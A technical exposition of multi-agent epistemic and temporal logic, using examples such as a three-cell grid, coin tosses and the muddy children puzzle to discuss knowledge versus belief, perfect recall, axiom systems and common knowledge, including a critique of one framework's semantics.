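| P_1 H_2 ∧ P_1 B_2 | true | true |
| K_1 (K_2 H_3 ∨ K_2 B_3) | true | true |
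| K_1 K_2 H_3 | false | true |
| K_1 K_2 H_1 | false | true |

Neither agent learns the colour of cell 2, because neither had any information about it to send.

The last row assumes that agent 1 is sure its message arrived, because otherwise it would not know that agent 2 knows H_1. If agent 1 were unsure, it would have to consider two worlds with the same colours, one in which agent 2 received the message and one in which it didn't, so eight worlds, one for each colouring, would be too few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example of the same kind, in which agents a and b both know p, but b does not know that a knows it. Representing this takes three worlds, and p is true in two of them.

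### Which properties give which principles

Some principles about knowledge hold in the grid at step 0 because of the properties of the relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each principle below holds under every valuation if and only if the relation has the property in the same row.

| Property of R_i | Definition | Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| reflexive | every world has a link to itself | K_i φ → φ | what the agent knows is true |
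| serial | every world has a link to at least one world | K_i φ → P_i φ | the agent does not believe contradictions |
| transitive | if w has a link to w′ and w′ to w″, then w has a link to w″ | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | the agent knows what it knows (positive introspection) |
| Euclidean | if w has links to w′ and w″, then w′ has a link to w″ | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | the agent knows what it does not know (negative introspection) |

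The reflexive case is the easiest to check. If w has a link to itself, then K_i φ holds at w only if φ is true at w. If w has no such link, let p be true everywhere except at w. Then K_i p is true at w, but p is false there.

Positive introspection follows from transitivity. Suppose φ is true at every world accessible from w. Transitivity makes any world two steps from w directly accessible from w, so φ is true there too. K_i φ is therefore true at every world accessible from w, so K_i K_i φ is true at w. Negative introspection follows if the relation is Euclidean. Suppose φ is false at some world u accessible from w. Since u is then accessible from every world accessible from w, K_i φ is false at all of them, so K_i ¬K_i φ is true at w.

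A relation that is both reflexive and Euclidean is also symmetric (every link runs both ways) and transitive, so it is an equivalence relation. It divides the worlds into blocks, and each world is linked to every world in its own block and to no others. At step 0, agent 1 has two blocks of four worlds, one for each colour of cell 1. Logicians often use S5, the logic of equivalence relations, for knowledge. For belief they often use KD45, the logic of relations that are serial, transitive and Euclidean but need not be reflexive.

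Philosophers dispute both introspection principles. The encyclopedia cites Timothy Williamson's case against positive introspection, which is based on slightly inexact observation. Suppose a sensor can be off by one degree, and the temperature is 20. The agent cannot rule out 19 or 21, but it can rule out 22, so it knows that the temperature is below 22. If the temperature were 21, the agent could not rule out 22 and would not know this. Since it cannot rule out 21, it does not know that it knows the temperature is below 22. The relation in this example isn't transitive, because it links 20 to 21 and 21 to 22 but not 20 to 22.

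Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection, a demanding principle that requires agents to know that they don't know something whenever they don't know it. Once a cell in the grid changes colour, there is reason to doubt negative introspection.

### Cell 3 turns black

Suppose that cell 3 turns black at step 2, and the actual world becomes HBB. Agent 1 cannot see cell 3 and has received no new message. It performs HOLD, the update that leaves a relation unchanged. We would expect agent 1 to still think that cell 3 is white.

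If the relation is reflexive, an agent cannot know something false. HBB has a link to itself, and H_3 is false there, so K_1 H_3 is also false there. Agent 1 therefore stops knowing that cell 3 is white when the cell turns black, whether or not agent 1 notices the change.

What agent 1 thinks instead depends on which links it deleted when it received agent 2's message. It could have deleted links in at least three ways. These all leave HHH and HBH as the only worlds accessible from HBH, so they agree until the cell changes, but from HBB they give different results.

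| Links that agent 1 deleted at step 1 | Accessible from HBB at step 2 | Agent 1's view of cell 3 | Properties of the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| all links to worlds where cell 3 is black | HHH, HBH | certain that it is white | serial, transitive, Euclidean |
| the same links, except those from a world to itself | HHH, HBH, HBB | knows neither colour | reflexive, transitive |
| all links between worlds that disagree on cell 3 | HHB, HBB | knows that it is black | reflexive, transitive, Euclidean |

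Deleting the links between worlds that disagree on cell 3 still leaves an equivalence relation, but it absurdly lets agent 1 learn that cell 3 is black without seeing it or hearing about it, just because the actual world is now in a different block.

Keeping each world's link to itself gives a more plausible result. Agent 1 no longer knows that cell 3 is white, because the cell is black. But agent 1 does not know that it has lost this knowledge, since in HHH and HBH it would still know H_3. Negative introspection fails, as it arguably should for someone who is unknowingly mistaken. The drawback is that P_1 B_3 is now true, although agent 1 has no doubt that the cell is white. P_1 B_3 now means only that a black cell is consistent with what agent 1 knows.

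Alshammari and Bennis need agent 1 to have a stale false belief, because in their account of the change, agent 1 performs HOLD and later has to stop thinking that cell 3 is white. Only deleting all links to worlds with a black cell 3 produces this belief. The deletion also fits their description of REFINE, which removes links to worlds that conflict with the new evidence. But it removes the link from HBB to itself, so the relation is no longer reflexive.

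The loss of reflexivity conflicts with another part of the paper's framework. The paper gives reflexivity and transitivity as common examples of conditions on a relation. It requires every update to preserve whichever conditions the designer has chosen, so a designer who chooses reflexivity cannot represent the paper's example.

A designer who chooses the conditions for belief can make the belief relation transitive and Euclidean by starting with an equivalence relation and deleting every link to an excluded world. If the links from w to w′ and from w′ to w″ both survive, then w″ is not excluded, so the link from w to w″, which the original relation contains because it is transitive, also survives. The new relation is therefore transitive, and the same reasoning shows that it is Euclidean. It is also serial as long as every world keeps at least one link.

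Another approach deletes worlds instead of links. *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (Renne, Sack and Yap, 2014) describes an update that pairs each world with each event that could have happened there. One pair links to another if the agent cannot rule out the second world when in the first, and cannot rule out the second event when the first happens. If the relations on worlds and events are both reflexive, so is the relation on pairs.

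If we treat agent 2's message as a single event that can happen only where K_2 H_3 is true, this update keeps only the four worlds where cell 3 is white, with all the links between them. The update works well for learning about a situation that stays the same. But it removes HBB, so the system has no world to move to when cell 3 turns black. The event could not change the colour either, because each pair has the same true atoms as the world it came from.

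### Knowledge and belief

Alshammari and Bennis say in a footnote that they use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably. Using one word for both is acceptable in itself, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues also let K stand for either, depending on the context. *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning about Agents in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the two words interchangeably too, but specifies that it means belief as described by KD45. Unless a paper specifies which it means, the formula K_1 H_3 is ambiguous. It implies that cell 3 is white if the relation is reflexive, and implies nothing about the cell otherwise. An engineer who proves that a vehicle "knows" the road is clear needs to know whether this means knowledge or belief, because a belief can be false.

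Having both operators in one language removes the ambiguity. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* uses S5 for knowledge and treats belief as something an agent may have to give up. In the grid, agent 1's knowledge relation could depend only on what it sees now, linking any two worlds that agree on cell 1. Its belief relation could depend on all the evidence it has received, including agent 2's message. With B_1 now meaning "agent 1 believes that", K_1 H_1 and B_1 H_3 are true at HBB, and K_1 H_3 is false.

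This also means that agent 1 did not know H_3 at step 1. If a cell can change colour without anyone telling agent 1, a message about its colour is never enough for agent 1 to know its present colour.

Combining the two operators also takes some care. Suppose that knowledge obeys negative introspection, beliefs are consistent, and agents believe whatever they know. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, F. Voorbraak showed in 1993 that any agent who believes it knows something must then know it. To see why, suppose an agent believes that it knows φ but does not know φ. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know φ, so it believes this too. It then believes both that it knows φ and that it does not, so its beliefs are inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

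If agents also believe that they know whatever they believe, knowledge and belief become identical, because an agent that believes φ believes that it knows φ, and therefore does know it. Keeping the two distinct requires dropping at least one of the four assumptions. The two relations just described for the grid violate the last assumption, since agent 1 believes that cell 3 is white but does not believe that it knows this.

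### Repairing a false belief

Deleting links can never correct agent 1's mistake. At HBB, its accessible worlds are HHH and HBH, which do not include the actual world. REFINE never adds links, so it cannot make the actual world accessible. If agent 1 learned that cell 3 was black and deleted its links to every world where cell 3 is white, it would have no accessible worlds left from HBB and would "know" everything.

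The update that Alshammari and Bennis call REVISE can add links as well as remove them. In their example, agent 2 uses it first. It observes a different colour in cell 3 from the one it predicts, but waits to see whether the mismatch persists, so that one faulty reading does not overturn a correct belief. When it does persist, agent 2 collects more evidence to find out which colour is now correct, an action they call EXPLORE. It then replaces its links to HHH and HBH with links to HHB and HBB, and sends agent 1 the formula K_2 B_3. Agent 1 makes the same replacement.

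Suppose agent 2 revises its relation at step 5 and agent 1 does so at step 6.

| Steps | Actual world | Accessible to agent 1 | Accessible to agent 2 | Who is right about cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HBH | HHH, HBH | HHH, HBH | both |
| 2 to 4 | HBB | HHH, HBH | HHH, HBH | neither |
| 5 | HBB | HHH, HBH | HHB, HBB | agent 2 |
| 6 | HBB | HHB, HBB | HHB, HBB | both |

To be mistaken, agent 2 needs a different relation from the one it had at step 0. That relation linked worlds that agree on cell 3, so from HBB it led only to worlds where the cell is black, and agent 2 would have known of the change immediately. Deleting those links would leave it with no accessible worlds. For agent 2 to be mistaken from step 2 to step 4 while its relation stays the same, the relation must already have links from HBB to HHH and HBH at step 1. The rule that links worlds with the same observation cannot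 provide them, because it assumes that an agent accepts every observation immediately.

REVISE must also change no more than the evidence requires. Agent 2 has observed nothing that gives it reason to doubt that cell 1 is white, so it keeps that belief and doesn't add links to BHB and BBB, even though cell 3 is black in both. The belief is based on a message from step 1, so it would be out of date if cell 1 had changed since then.

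After revision, HBB is accessible from itself again, and both agents are right about cell 3. The relations are still not reflexive, because HHH and HBH have no links to themselves. If the cell turned white again, both agents could make the opposite mistake.

### Logical omniscience

Under this definition, every agent knows all logical truths and all the logical consequences of what it knows, an idealisation called the problem of logical omniscience. If ψ follows logically from φ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is true, so an agent who knows φ also knows ψ. This argument doesn't depend on any property of the relation, such as reflexivity or transitivity, so it applies to belief as well as knowledge.

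This does no harm in the grid, where getting from "cell 1 is white" to "cell 1 is not black" takes little effort. But it matters for harder problems. A formula can describe the multiplication of two binary numbers of a fixed length, so an eavesdropper who knows the product of two large primes would count as knowing the primes, because only one pair fits. The definition cannot express that a secret is safe because working it out would take too long.

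The main reply is that K_i φ describes implicit knowledge, meaning what follows from an agent's information whether or not the agent has worked it out. This is the right notion for many engineering questions. A designer can ask whether the sensors and messages provide enough information to detect a change, and leave the computation for later. But the time an agent needs to draw a conclusion can matter when there is a deadline. "Agent 1 knows within five steps that cell 3 is black" is true if the decisive information arrives by step 5, even if the agent's program needs another ten steps to draw the conclusion. Checking the eight worlds of a three-cell strip takes almost no time, but a strip of 30 cells has more than a billion worlds.

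Awareness logic, which Fagin and Halpern introduced in 1987, adds explicit knowledge to the language. Each agent has a set of formulas it is aware of, and it explicitly knows φ if it implicitly knows φ and φ is in the set. The set need not contain the consequences of its members, so an agent can explicitly know φ without explicitly knowing everything that follows from it. But the logic does not determine what belongs in the set. To represent an agent that needs ten steps to reach a conclusion, the modeller has to add the conclusion to the set after ten steps, which requires a separate account of how the agent reasons.

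According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka suggested a different solution, in which agents may fail to rule out "impossible worlds" that contain hidden contradictions. If φ is true and ψ is false in one of these worlds, an agent can know φ without knowing ψ. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's responses to the problem fail. Jago also finds that a proposal by M. J. Cresswell, once repaired, becomes an account of knowledge as a relation to sentences, a kind of account that defenders of possible worlds often criticise.

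## What an agent can know about the future

The truth of K_i Xφ, "agent i knows that φ will hold at the next step", depends on what happens after each world that the agent cannot rule out. Alshammari and Bennis give every accessible world the same continuation, the actual one. An older tradition uses every possible run of the system that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual run so far. The two approaches give different results for even the simplest statements about the future.

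### Keeping the actual future

Alshammari and Bennis define K_i φ as true at step t of a run r if φ is true at step t of r[t ↦ w′] for every world w′ accessible from r(t). The run r[t ↦ w′] has w′ at step t and agrees with r at every other step. Every run used to evaluate K_i φ therefore has the same future as the actual run r, and only the present world can differ.

Suppose a coin lies tails up at step 0. At step 1 someone tosses it, and it lands heads and stays that way. Let h be the atom "the coin shows heads". Agent 1 sees the coin at every step, so at step 0 its only accessible world is the one with tails. Replacing the world at step 0 with that one leaves the run unchanged, so Xh is still true. K_1 Xh is therefore true at step 0, so agent 1 knows the result of the toss in advance. If the coin had landed tails, K_1 X¬h would have been true instead.

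The same thing happens with any formula. Because the language has no past operators, the value of φ at step t + 1 depends only on the worlds and accessibility relations from step t + 1 on. Replacing the world at step t affects none of these, so Xφ has the same value on r[t ↦ w′] as on r. Whenever at least one world is accessible, it follows that

K_i Xφ ↔ Xφ

for every φ. The agent knows whatever will be true at the next step, however little it can observe. Since φ can contain further time operators, this foresight extends to any number of steps. Since φ can also contain knowledge operators, agent 1 knows in advance what agent 2 is about to learn.

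A coin that never moves gives an even odder result. It lies heads up under a cup, and agent 2 cannot see it, so both heads and tails are accessible. K_2 Xh is true, because the coin will in fact show heads at the next step, but K_2 h is false, so agent 2 knows that the coin will show heads without knowing that it shows heads now. It cannot infer one from the other, because the clause makes it consider a run that the system cannot produce, in which the untouched coin shows tails now and heads at the next step.

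The bounded operators have the same problem, because an agent can count as knowing that φ will last without any evidence that it will. If at least one world is accessible, K_i G_[0,5) φ is true exactly when the agent knows φ now and φ in fact holds for the next four steps.

None of this undermines the requirements Alshammari and Bennis actually write. Their requirement for a group's recovery applies K_i to a description of the current environment and keeps the time operators outside K_i. Every agent must know the new condition within a deadline and go on knowing it for some time. If the description has no time operators, its truth value does not depend on the future that the clause supplies. However, their definition allows any formula as the description. If an engineer chose "the road will stay clear for five steps", the agents would meet the requirement too easily.

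### Considering every run that fits the evidence

An interpreted system consists of a set of runs, with a local state for each agent at each step, and a valuation that fixes which atoms are true at each point. A point (r, n) is a run r and a step n. In the version that Halpern and colleagues use, K_i φ is true at (r, n) if φ is true at every point (r′, n′) where agent i has the same local state as at (r, n). The agent cannot distinguish these points from (r, n). If φ is about the future, its truth at (r′, n′) depends on the future of r′.

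The tossed coin has two runs, one on which it lands heads and one on which it lands tails. Agent 1 has the same local state at step 0 of both, so it knows neither Xh nor X¬h. The table compares the two clauses at step 0 of the run on which the coin lands heads.

| Formula | Actual future kept | All indistinguishable runs |
|---|---|---|
| Xh | true | true |
| K_1 Xh | true | false |
| P_1 X¬h | false | true |
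| K_1 (Xh ∨ X¬h) | true | true |
| X K_1 h | true | true |
| K_1 X K_1 h | true | false |

Both clauses imply that agent 1 will know the result at step 1, when it sees the coin, but only one implies that it already knows at step 0 that it will find heads.

An agent in an interpreted system can still know something about the future. If the coin has two heads, every run has heads at step 1, and K_1 Xh is true. Such knowledge comes from the way the system works. *Tableau-based decision procedure for full coalitional multiagent temporal-epistemic logic of linear time* (Goranko and Shkatov, 2009) describes the knowledge operators of single-run logics as having an implicit "on all runs" built in. The time operators follow one run, and K_i extends the evaluation to the others.

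In *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, Huang and van der Meyden (2011) add an agent that observes the system's entire state and always knows the time. This agent knows φ exactly when φ holds on every run that shares the actual run's history up to now. No agent whose local state depends only on what has happened so far can know more about the future, because all runs with the same history look the same to it at this point. Even an agent that observes everything therefore cannot know how a fair coin will land, but under the clause of Alshammari and Bennis, an agent that observes nothing does know this.

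To repair that clause, K_i has to range over the runs the system can produce, and the accessibility relations at later steps have to depend on the run. In the three-cell grid, agent 1 deleted certain links because agent 2 reported a white cell. On a run where the cell was black, agent 2 would have reported something else, and agent 1 would have deleted different links. With both changes, the result is essentially an interpreted system. Bollig and colleagues define KMTL this way from the start. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) do the same in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, where they want to express whether a rejected job applicant knows what different application would have succeeded.

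### What the agent remembers

Which runs fit the evidence depends on how much of the evidence the agent still has. Suppose agent i makes one observation at each step. Two points (r, n) and (r′, n′) are then indistinguishable to an agent with

- only its current observation, if the observation at (r, n) is the same as at (r′, n′)
- a clock, if the current observations are the same and n = n′
- bounded recall with window k, if the current observations are the same and so are the k before them
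- synchronous perfect recall, if n = n′ and the observations are the same at every step from 0 to n.

Huang and van der Meyden study the agent with a clock, because protocols often rely on timeouts, which an agent without a clock cannot use. Bounded recall comes from *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu, 2020). An agent has only its current observation when its recall window is 0, and perfect recall when the window is unlimited.

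To compare the four, suppose an agent can see a lamp but not a valve, and wants to know whether the valve is open. The system has two runs. On the quiet run, the lamp never lights and the valve opens at step 5. On the flash run, the lamp lights only at step 2, when the valve opens. On both runs, the valve stays open once it has opened. Let v be the atom "the valve is open". The table gives the value of K_i v along the flash run for each type of agent.

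| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | off | off | on | off | off | off | off |
| v | false | false | true | true | true | true | true |
| K_i v, current observation only | false | false | true | false | false | false | false |
| K_i v, with a clock | false | false | true | false | false | true | true |
| K_i v, bounded recall, window 1 | false | false | true | true | false | false | false |
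| K_i v, synchronous perfect recall | false | false | true | true | true | true | true |

When the lamp lights, all four agents know that the valve is open. One step later the lamp is off, and the agent that sees only its current observation cannot rule out that it is still step 0. The agent with a clock knows that it is step 3 but no longer knows whether there was a flash. It regains its knowledge at step 5, when the valve is open on both runs. The agent with window 1 remembers the flash for one step and then permanently loses its knowledge that the valve is open, because two "off" observations in a row also occur at the start. Only the agent with perfect recall keeps the knowledge throughout.

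An agent with a clock can also learn from the absence of a flash. If it sees that the lamp is off at step 2, it concludes that it is on the quiet run and knows that the valve will open in exactly three steps. By step 3 it has forgotten this, unless it also has perfect recall.

The right window size depends on what the agent has to keep track of. Belardinelli and colleagues use a variant of the two-train tunnel example in which a train leaves the queue after waiting three steps for a green light. With a window of 5, the train can tell how long it has been waiting. If it had only its current observation, that observation would have to include the count.

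An agent with a longer memory window can tell more points apart, so it keeps all its knowledge of plain facts and may also know facts it did not know with a shorter window. At step 4 of the flash run, for example, the agent does not know that the valve is open if its window is 1, but it does with perfect recall. A check simplified by using a short window therefore cannot show that an eavesdropper with a longer memory stays ignorant.

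### Remembering without a clock

An agent can have perfect recall without a clock. Halpern and colleagues define perfect recall using the sequence of an agent's local states, with consecutive repetitions omitted. An agent has perfect recall if this sequence is the same at any two points the agent cannot distinguish. An agent whose local state goes a, a, b, b, b has the same sequence as one whose local state goes a, b, so it remembers what it saw and in what order, but not for how long.

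Bollig distinguishes synchronous from asynchronous systems by whether every agent can see a tick at each step. In a synchronous system, an agent notices a step even if it observes nothing else. In an asynchronous system, an agent does not notice steps at which it observes nothing, so it can become unsure how much time has passed.

Asynchronous knowledge is useful for analysing concurrent programs, which consist of threads that take turns to run. In *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025), a thread's information does not change between its own steps. If it knew φ at its last step, it still knows φ now, however many steps the other threads have taken. The condition for knowing φ is stricter as a result, because the thread cannot distinguish its last step from the later moments before its next step, and φ must be true at all of them. A thread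 can therefore read a shared variable without knowing its value in this sense, if another thread might change the variable before the first thread runs again.

### Knowing that something will last

The formula K_i G_[0,β) φ means that agent i knows now that φ holds at each of the next β steps, counting the present one. G_[0,β) K_i φ means that at each of those steps, agent i knows that φ holds at that step. Whether either formula implies the other depends on the agent's memory and learning.

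Consider a synchronous system where agent i has perfect recall. If the agent cannot distinguish two runs at step n + 1, it could not distinguish them at step n either, because the observations up to step n + 1 include those up to step n. This gives the perfect-recall axiom

K_i Xφ → X K_i φ.

Suppose the agent knows Xφ at step n of a run r, and let r′ be any run that it cannot distinguish from r at step n + 1. It could not distinguish the two runs at step n either, so Xφ is true at step n of r′, and φ is true at step n + 1 of r′. This holds for every such r′, so the agent knows φ at step n + 1 of r.

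Induction on β extends the axiom to the bounded operator:

K_i G_[0,β) φ → G_[0,β) K_i φ.

For β = 1, both sides are equivalent to K_i φ. Suppose that the implication holds at every point for some β, and that K_i G_[0,β+1) φ is true.

1. Unrolling the time operator gives K_i (φ ∧ X G_[0,β) φ).
2. An agent who knows a conjunction knows both parts, so K_i φ and K_i X G_[0,β) φ are true.
3. The perfect-recall axiom, with G_[0,β) φ in place of φ, turns K_i X G_[0,β) φ into X K_i G_[0,β) φ.
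4. Applying the assumption at the next step gives X G_[0,β) K_i φ.
5. K_i φ ∧ X G_[0,β) K_i φ is the unrolled form of G_[0,β+1) K_i φ.

The implication fails for agents that forget. At step 2 of the flash run, the agent with a clock sees the lamp and knows the valve will be open for the next three steps, so K_i G_[0,3) v is true. At step 3 it no longer knows the valve is open, so G_[0,3) K_i v is false at step 2.

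It can also fail for an agent that remembers everything but has no clock. Suppose a door code works at steps 0 and 1 and never again, and the agent's screen changes once, at step 1. At step 0 the agent knows that the code works now and will work at the next step. At step 1 it sees that the screen has changed but can't tell how long ago, so it doesn't know that the code still works. If φ is "the code works", then at step 0 K_i G_[0,2) φ is true and G_[0,2) K_i φ is false. As Halpern and colleagues point out, remembering everything is enough for the corresponding law without a time limit, "if an agent knows that φ will always hold, it will always know φ", but with a time limit the agent also needs a clock.

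An agent with perfect recall can stop knowing φ, because φ can become false. For example, an agent who sees that a coin shows tails no longer knows this after a toss turns up heads. However, Bollig proves that if an agent with synchronous perfect recall knows φ now, then at every later step it knows that φ was true at some point. Stating this requires a past operator, which the language of Alshammari and Bennis lacks.

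### Learning breaks the converse

Suppose a guard i looks at a door at each step and sees that it is shut. Let φ be "the door is shut". Then G_[0,3) K_i φ is true at step 0, because the guard knows φ at steps 0, 1 and 2. But K_i G_[0,3) φ is false at step 0, because the guard cannot yet rule out a run on which someone opens the door at step 1. Knowing φ at every step does not imply knowing at the start that φ will last, because the guard learns something new at each step.

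The converse holds if the agent never learns. In a synchronous system, "no learning" means that if the agent cannot distinguish two runs at step n, it cannot distinguish them at step n + 1 either. This gives the axiom

X K_i φ → K_i Xφ,

and the induction above then works in reverse. If the agent knows φ at the next step, φ must be true there on every run that it cannot distinguish from the actual one now, because it will still be unable to distinguish those runs then.

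Few agents of practical interest satisfy this condition. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1986 paper by Ladner and Reif, where it arises from blindfold games. A player who receives no information during the game can only follow a plan fixed in advance. If the system is also synchronous and all runs begin in the same state, including the agents' local states, then no agent can ever tell two runs apart at the same step, so all agents know the same things.

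More ordinary agents do learn, but only from what they observe. Under a condition called "no miracles", if an agent cannot distinguish two histories and cannot distinguish the events that come next, it cannot distinguish the histories extended by those events. According to *Merging frameworks for interaction*, perfect recall and no miracles are among the conditions that characterise the histories that can result from updates pairing worlds with events.

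The clause that keeps the actual future gives the wrong result for both axioms. Suppose someone tosses the coin under a cup and it lands heads. The clause makes K_1 Xh true at step 0, but agent 1 does not know h at step 1, so the perfect-recall axiom fails even though agent 1 has forgotten nothing. The no-learning axiom holds for every agent whose accessibility relation is reflexive, whether or not the agent learns. If the agent will know φ at the next step, φ will be true there, and under this clause that is enough for the agent to know Xφ now.

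The covered toss also shows why perfect recall concerns runs rather than worlds. At step 0, agent 1 can see the coin, so only the world with tails is accessible. At step 1, both worlds are accessible, but agent 1 has not lost any information, because it could not rule out either run at step 0 and still cannot. Under perfect recall, an agent never again considers a run possible once it has ruled that run out, but a world it has ruled out can become possible again as the runs progress.

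### Knowing that something will happen

Let m be the atom "the message has arrived", which stays true once it is true. There are again two orders:

- K_i (⊤ U_[0,3] m) means that the agent knows now that the message will arrive within three steps.
- ⊤ U_[0,3] K_i m means that within three steps the agent will know that the message has arrived.

Suppose a reliable network always delivers the message at step 1, 2 or 3, while an unreliable one either delivers it at one of those steps or loses it. In each case below, the message actually arrives at step 2. The agent with a clock also has perfect recall. The values are for step 0.

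| Network | What the agent has | K_i (⊤ U_[0,3] m) | ⊤ U_[0,3] K_i m |
|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | a clock and a view of its inbox | true | true |
| reliable | a clock only | true | true |
| reliable | neither | true | false |
| unreliable | a clock and a view of its inbox | false | true |
| unreliable | a clock only | false | false |

On the unreliable network, the agent that can see its inbox learns at step 2 that the message has arrived, but it did not know beforehand that the message would arrive. On the reliable network, the agent with neither a clock nor a view of its inbox knows at every step that the message will have arrived within three steps. This agent never knows that the message has arrived, because it cannot rule out still being at step 0.

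The agent that has a clock but cannot see its inbox learns of the message at step 3 because the deadline has passed. More generally, in a synchronous system with perfect recall, an agent that knows a lasting change will happen by a deadline will know by the deadline that it has happened. If m stays true once it is true, "m within three steps" is equivalent to XXXm. If the agent knows XXXm, applying the perfect-recall axiom three times gives XXX K_i m, so the agent knows m by the deadline.

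This does not work for a passing event. Suppose a phone rings for a single step, at step 1, 2 or 3, while the agent is out of earshot. The agent knows at step 0 that the phone will ring within three steps. But it never knows that the phone is ringing at that moment because, as far as it can tell, the phone might ring at one of the other two steps instead. At step 3 the agent knows that the phone has rung, and a language with past operators can express this.

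A requirement to react to an event usually needs the time operator outside the knowledge operator. "The agent knows that a warning will come within three steps" can be true even if the agent never notices the warning, whereas "Within three steps the agent knows that a warning has come" is true only if the agent notices it.

### Complete sets of axioms

Halpern and colleagues asked which axioms are enough to prove every law of knowledge and time, given various assumptions about the agents. An axiom system is sound for a class of systems if it proves only formulas that are true at every point of every system in the class, and complete if it proves all such formulas.

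Their basic axiom system combines the S5 principles for knowledge with standard axioms for the next operator and an until operator without a deadline, including the unrolling rule for until. None of these axioms connects knowledge with time. The table gives the axioms that must be added for one or more agents when the language does not include common knowledge.

| Assumptions about the agents | Axioms to add |
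|---|---|
| none, or only that the system is synchronous | none |
| perfect recall, synchronous | K_i Xφ → X K_i φ |
| perfect recall | a longer axiom, given below |
| no learning, synchronous | X K_i φ → K_i Xφ |
| no learning | (K_i φ U K_i ψ) → K_i (K_i φ U K_i ψ) |
| perfect recall and no learning, synchronous | K_i Xφ → X K_i φ and X K_i φ → K_i Xφ |
| perfect recall and no learning | the longer axiom and the one for no learning |

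The general axiom for no learning means that if an agent will keep knowing φ until it knows ψ, then it already knows that it will. In a synchronous system with perfect recall and no learning, K_i X φ and X K_i φ are equivalent.

Perfect recall without a clock turned out to be harder than expected. An early draft of the 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi conjectured that it would be enough to add "if an agent knows that φ will always hold, it will always know φ". Van der Meyden showed in 1994 that this does not prove everything, and the complete system needs

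K_i φ ∧ X(K_i ψ ∧ ¬K_i χ) → P_i (K_i φ U (K_i ψ U ¬χ)).

Suppose the agent knows φ now, and at the next step it will know ψ but consider it possible that χ is false. Since it never forgets, it must already consider possible a run that leads to such a situation. On that run it may know φ for a while longer, and then ψ for a while, before χ is false. The axiom has to allow for these delays because the agent doesn't know how long it stays in each local state. Substituting ⊤ for φ and ψ reduces the axiom to "if the agent knows that χ will always hold, it will know χ at the next step", from which the conjectured axiom follows.

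The first row of the table shows that synchrony alone adds no axioms. Goranko and Shkatov find the same for a richer language with common knowledge, where adding a clock without assumptions about remembering or learning does not change which formulas can be true. This is because a language with only future operators cannot state what time it is. Adding the operator Y ("yesterday") makes this possible, since ¬Y⊤ is true only at step 0 and Y¬Y⊤ only at step 1. "If it is step 1, the agent knows that it is step 1" then becomes a formula that holds in every synchronous system. Past operators also simplify the axiom for perfect recall, which becomes the mirror image of the one for no learning, with "since" in place of "until".

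Some combinations of assumptions have no complete set of axioms that an algorithm could list. Halpern and colleagues give the example of two or more agents that never learn, in a system that need not be synchronous but where all runs begin in the same state. *Interactions between Knowledge and Time in a First-Order Logic for Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2014) extends the completeness results for other combinations to languages that can express "every request" or "some user", provided that a formula directly under a knowledge or time operator leaves at most one individual unspecified.

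The axioms also cover the bounded operators, because formulas with these operators can be rewritten as formulas with X, and the complete systems prove every valid formula of that kind. For synchronous agents with perfect recall, a proof about deadlines therefore needs only one axiom linking knowledge and time, K_i Xφ → X K_i φ.

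## Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and deadlines

When several agents have to act together, each agent's choice can depend on what the others know. The simplest group operator is mutual knowledge, E_N φ, which means that every agent in the group N knows φ. It abbreviates the conjunction of K_i φ for every agent i in N, so for two agents it is K_1 φ ∧ K_2 φ.

The dual of E_N, ¬E_N ¬φ, means that at least one agent in the group cannot rule out φ, so it is equivalent to the disjunction of P_i φ over the members. In the three-cell grid before any messages, agent 2 sees that cell 3 is white, but ¬E_N ¬B_3 is true because agent 1 cannot rule out that the cell is black.

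### Everyone can know a fact without knowing that everyone knows it

Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have muddy foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Let m be the atom "at least one child is muddy". The four possible worlds are 11, 10, 01 and 00, where the first digit is for Alice, the second is for Bob, 1 means muddy and 0 means clean.

| World | Alice cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out | m | E_N m | E_N E_N m |
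|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11, 01 | 11, 10 | true | true | false |
| 10 | 10, 00 | 10, 11 | true | false | false |
| 01 | 01, 11 | 01, 00 | true | false | false |
| 00 | 00, 10 | 00, 01 | false | false | false |

In the actual world, 11, each child sees mud on the other, so both know m and E_N m is true. But Alice cannot rule out 01, where Bob would see no mud and would not know m. She therefore does not know that Bob knows m, so E_N E_N m is false.

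*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) introduces the subject with a puzzle in which the missing level of knowledge matters. The children's father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The announcement removes world 00. Both children answer "no" to the first question, which removes 10 and 01, since in either world the muddy child would have seen a clean forehead and answered "yes". Only 11 is left, so both answer "yes" to the second question.

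Without the announcement, neither child could ever have answered "yes", although both already knew what their father told them. In world 10, Alice could not have ruled out 00, so the other child would have learned nothing from her "no". Telling each child privately would not have helped either, because neither would have learned anything about what the other knew.

### Common knowledge and distributed knowledge

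The levels of mutual knowledge continue without end, and two more group operators complete the picture:

- E_N^1 φ is E_N φ, and E_N^(k+1) φ is E_N E_N^k φ.
- C_N φ, common knowledge, means that E_N^k φ is true for every k from 1 upwards.
- D_N φ, distributed knowledge, means that φ is true at every world that no member can rule out.

E_N^k φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world reachable in k links, where each link may belong to any member. C_N φ is true if φ is true at every world reachable in any number of links. World 00, where m is false, is two links from 11 because Alice cannot rule out 01 at 11 and Bob cannot rule out 00 at 01, so m has one level of mutual knowledge at 11 but not two. Halpern and Moses show that with k muddy children, m has k − 1 levels before the father speaks, while the children need k to solve the puzzle. His announcement makes m common knowledge.

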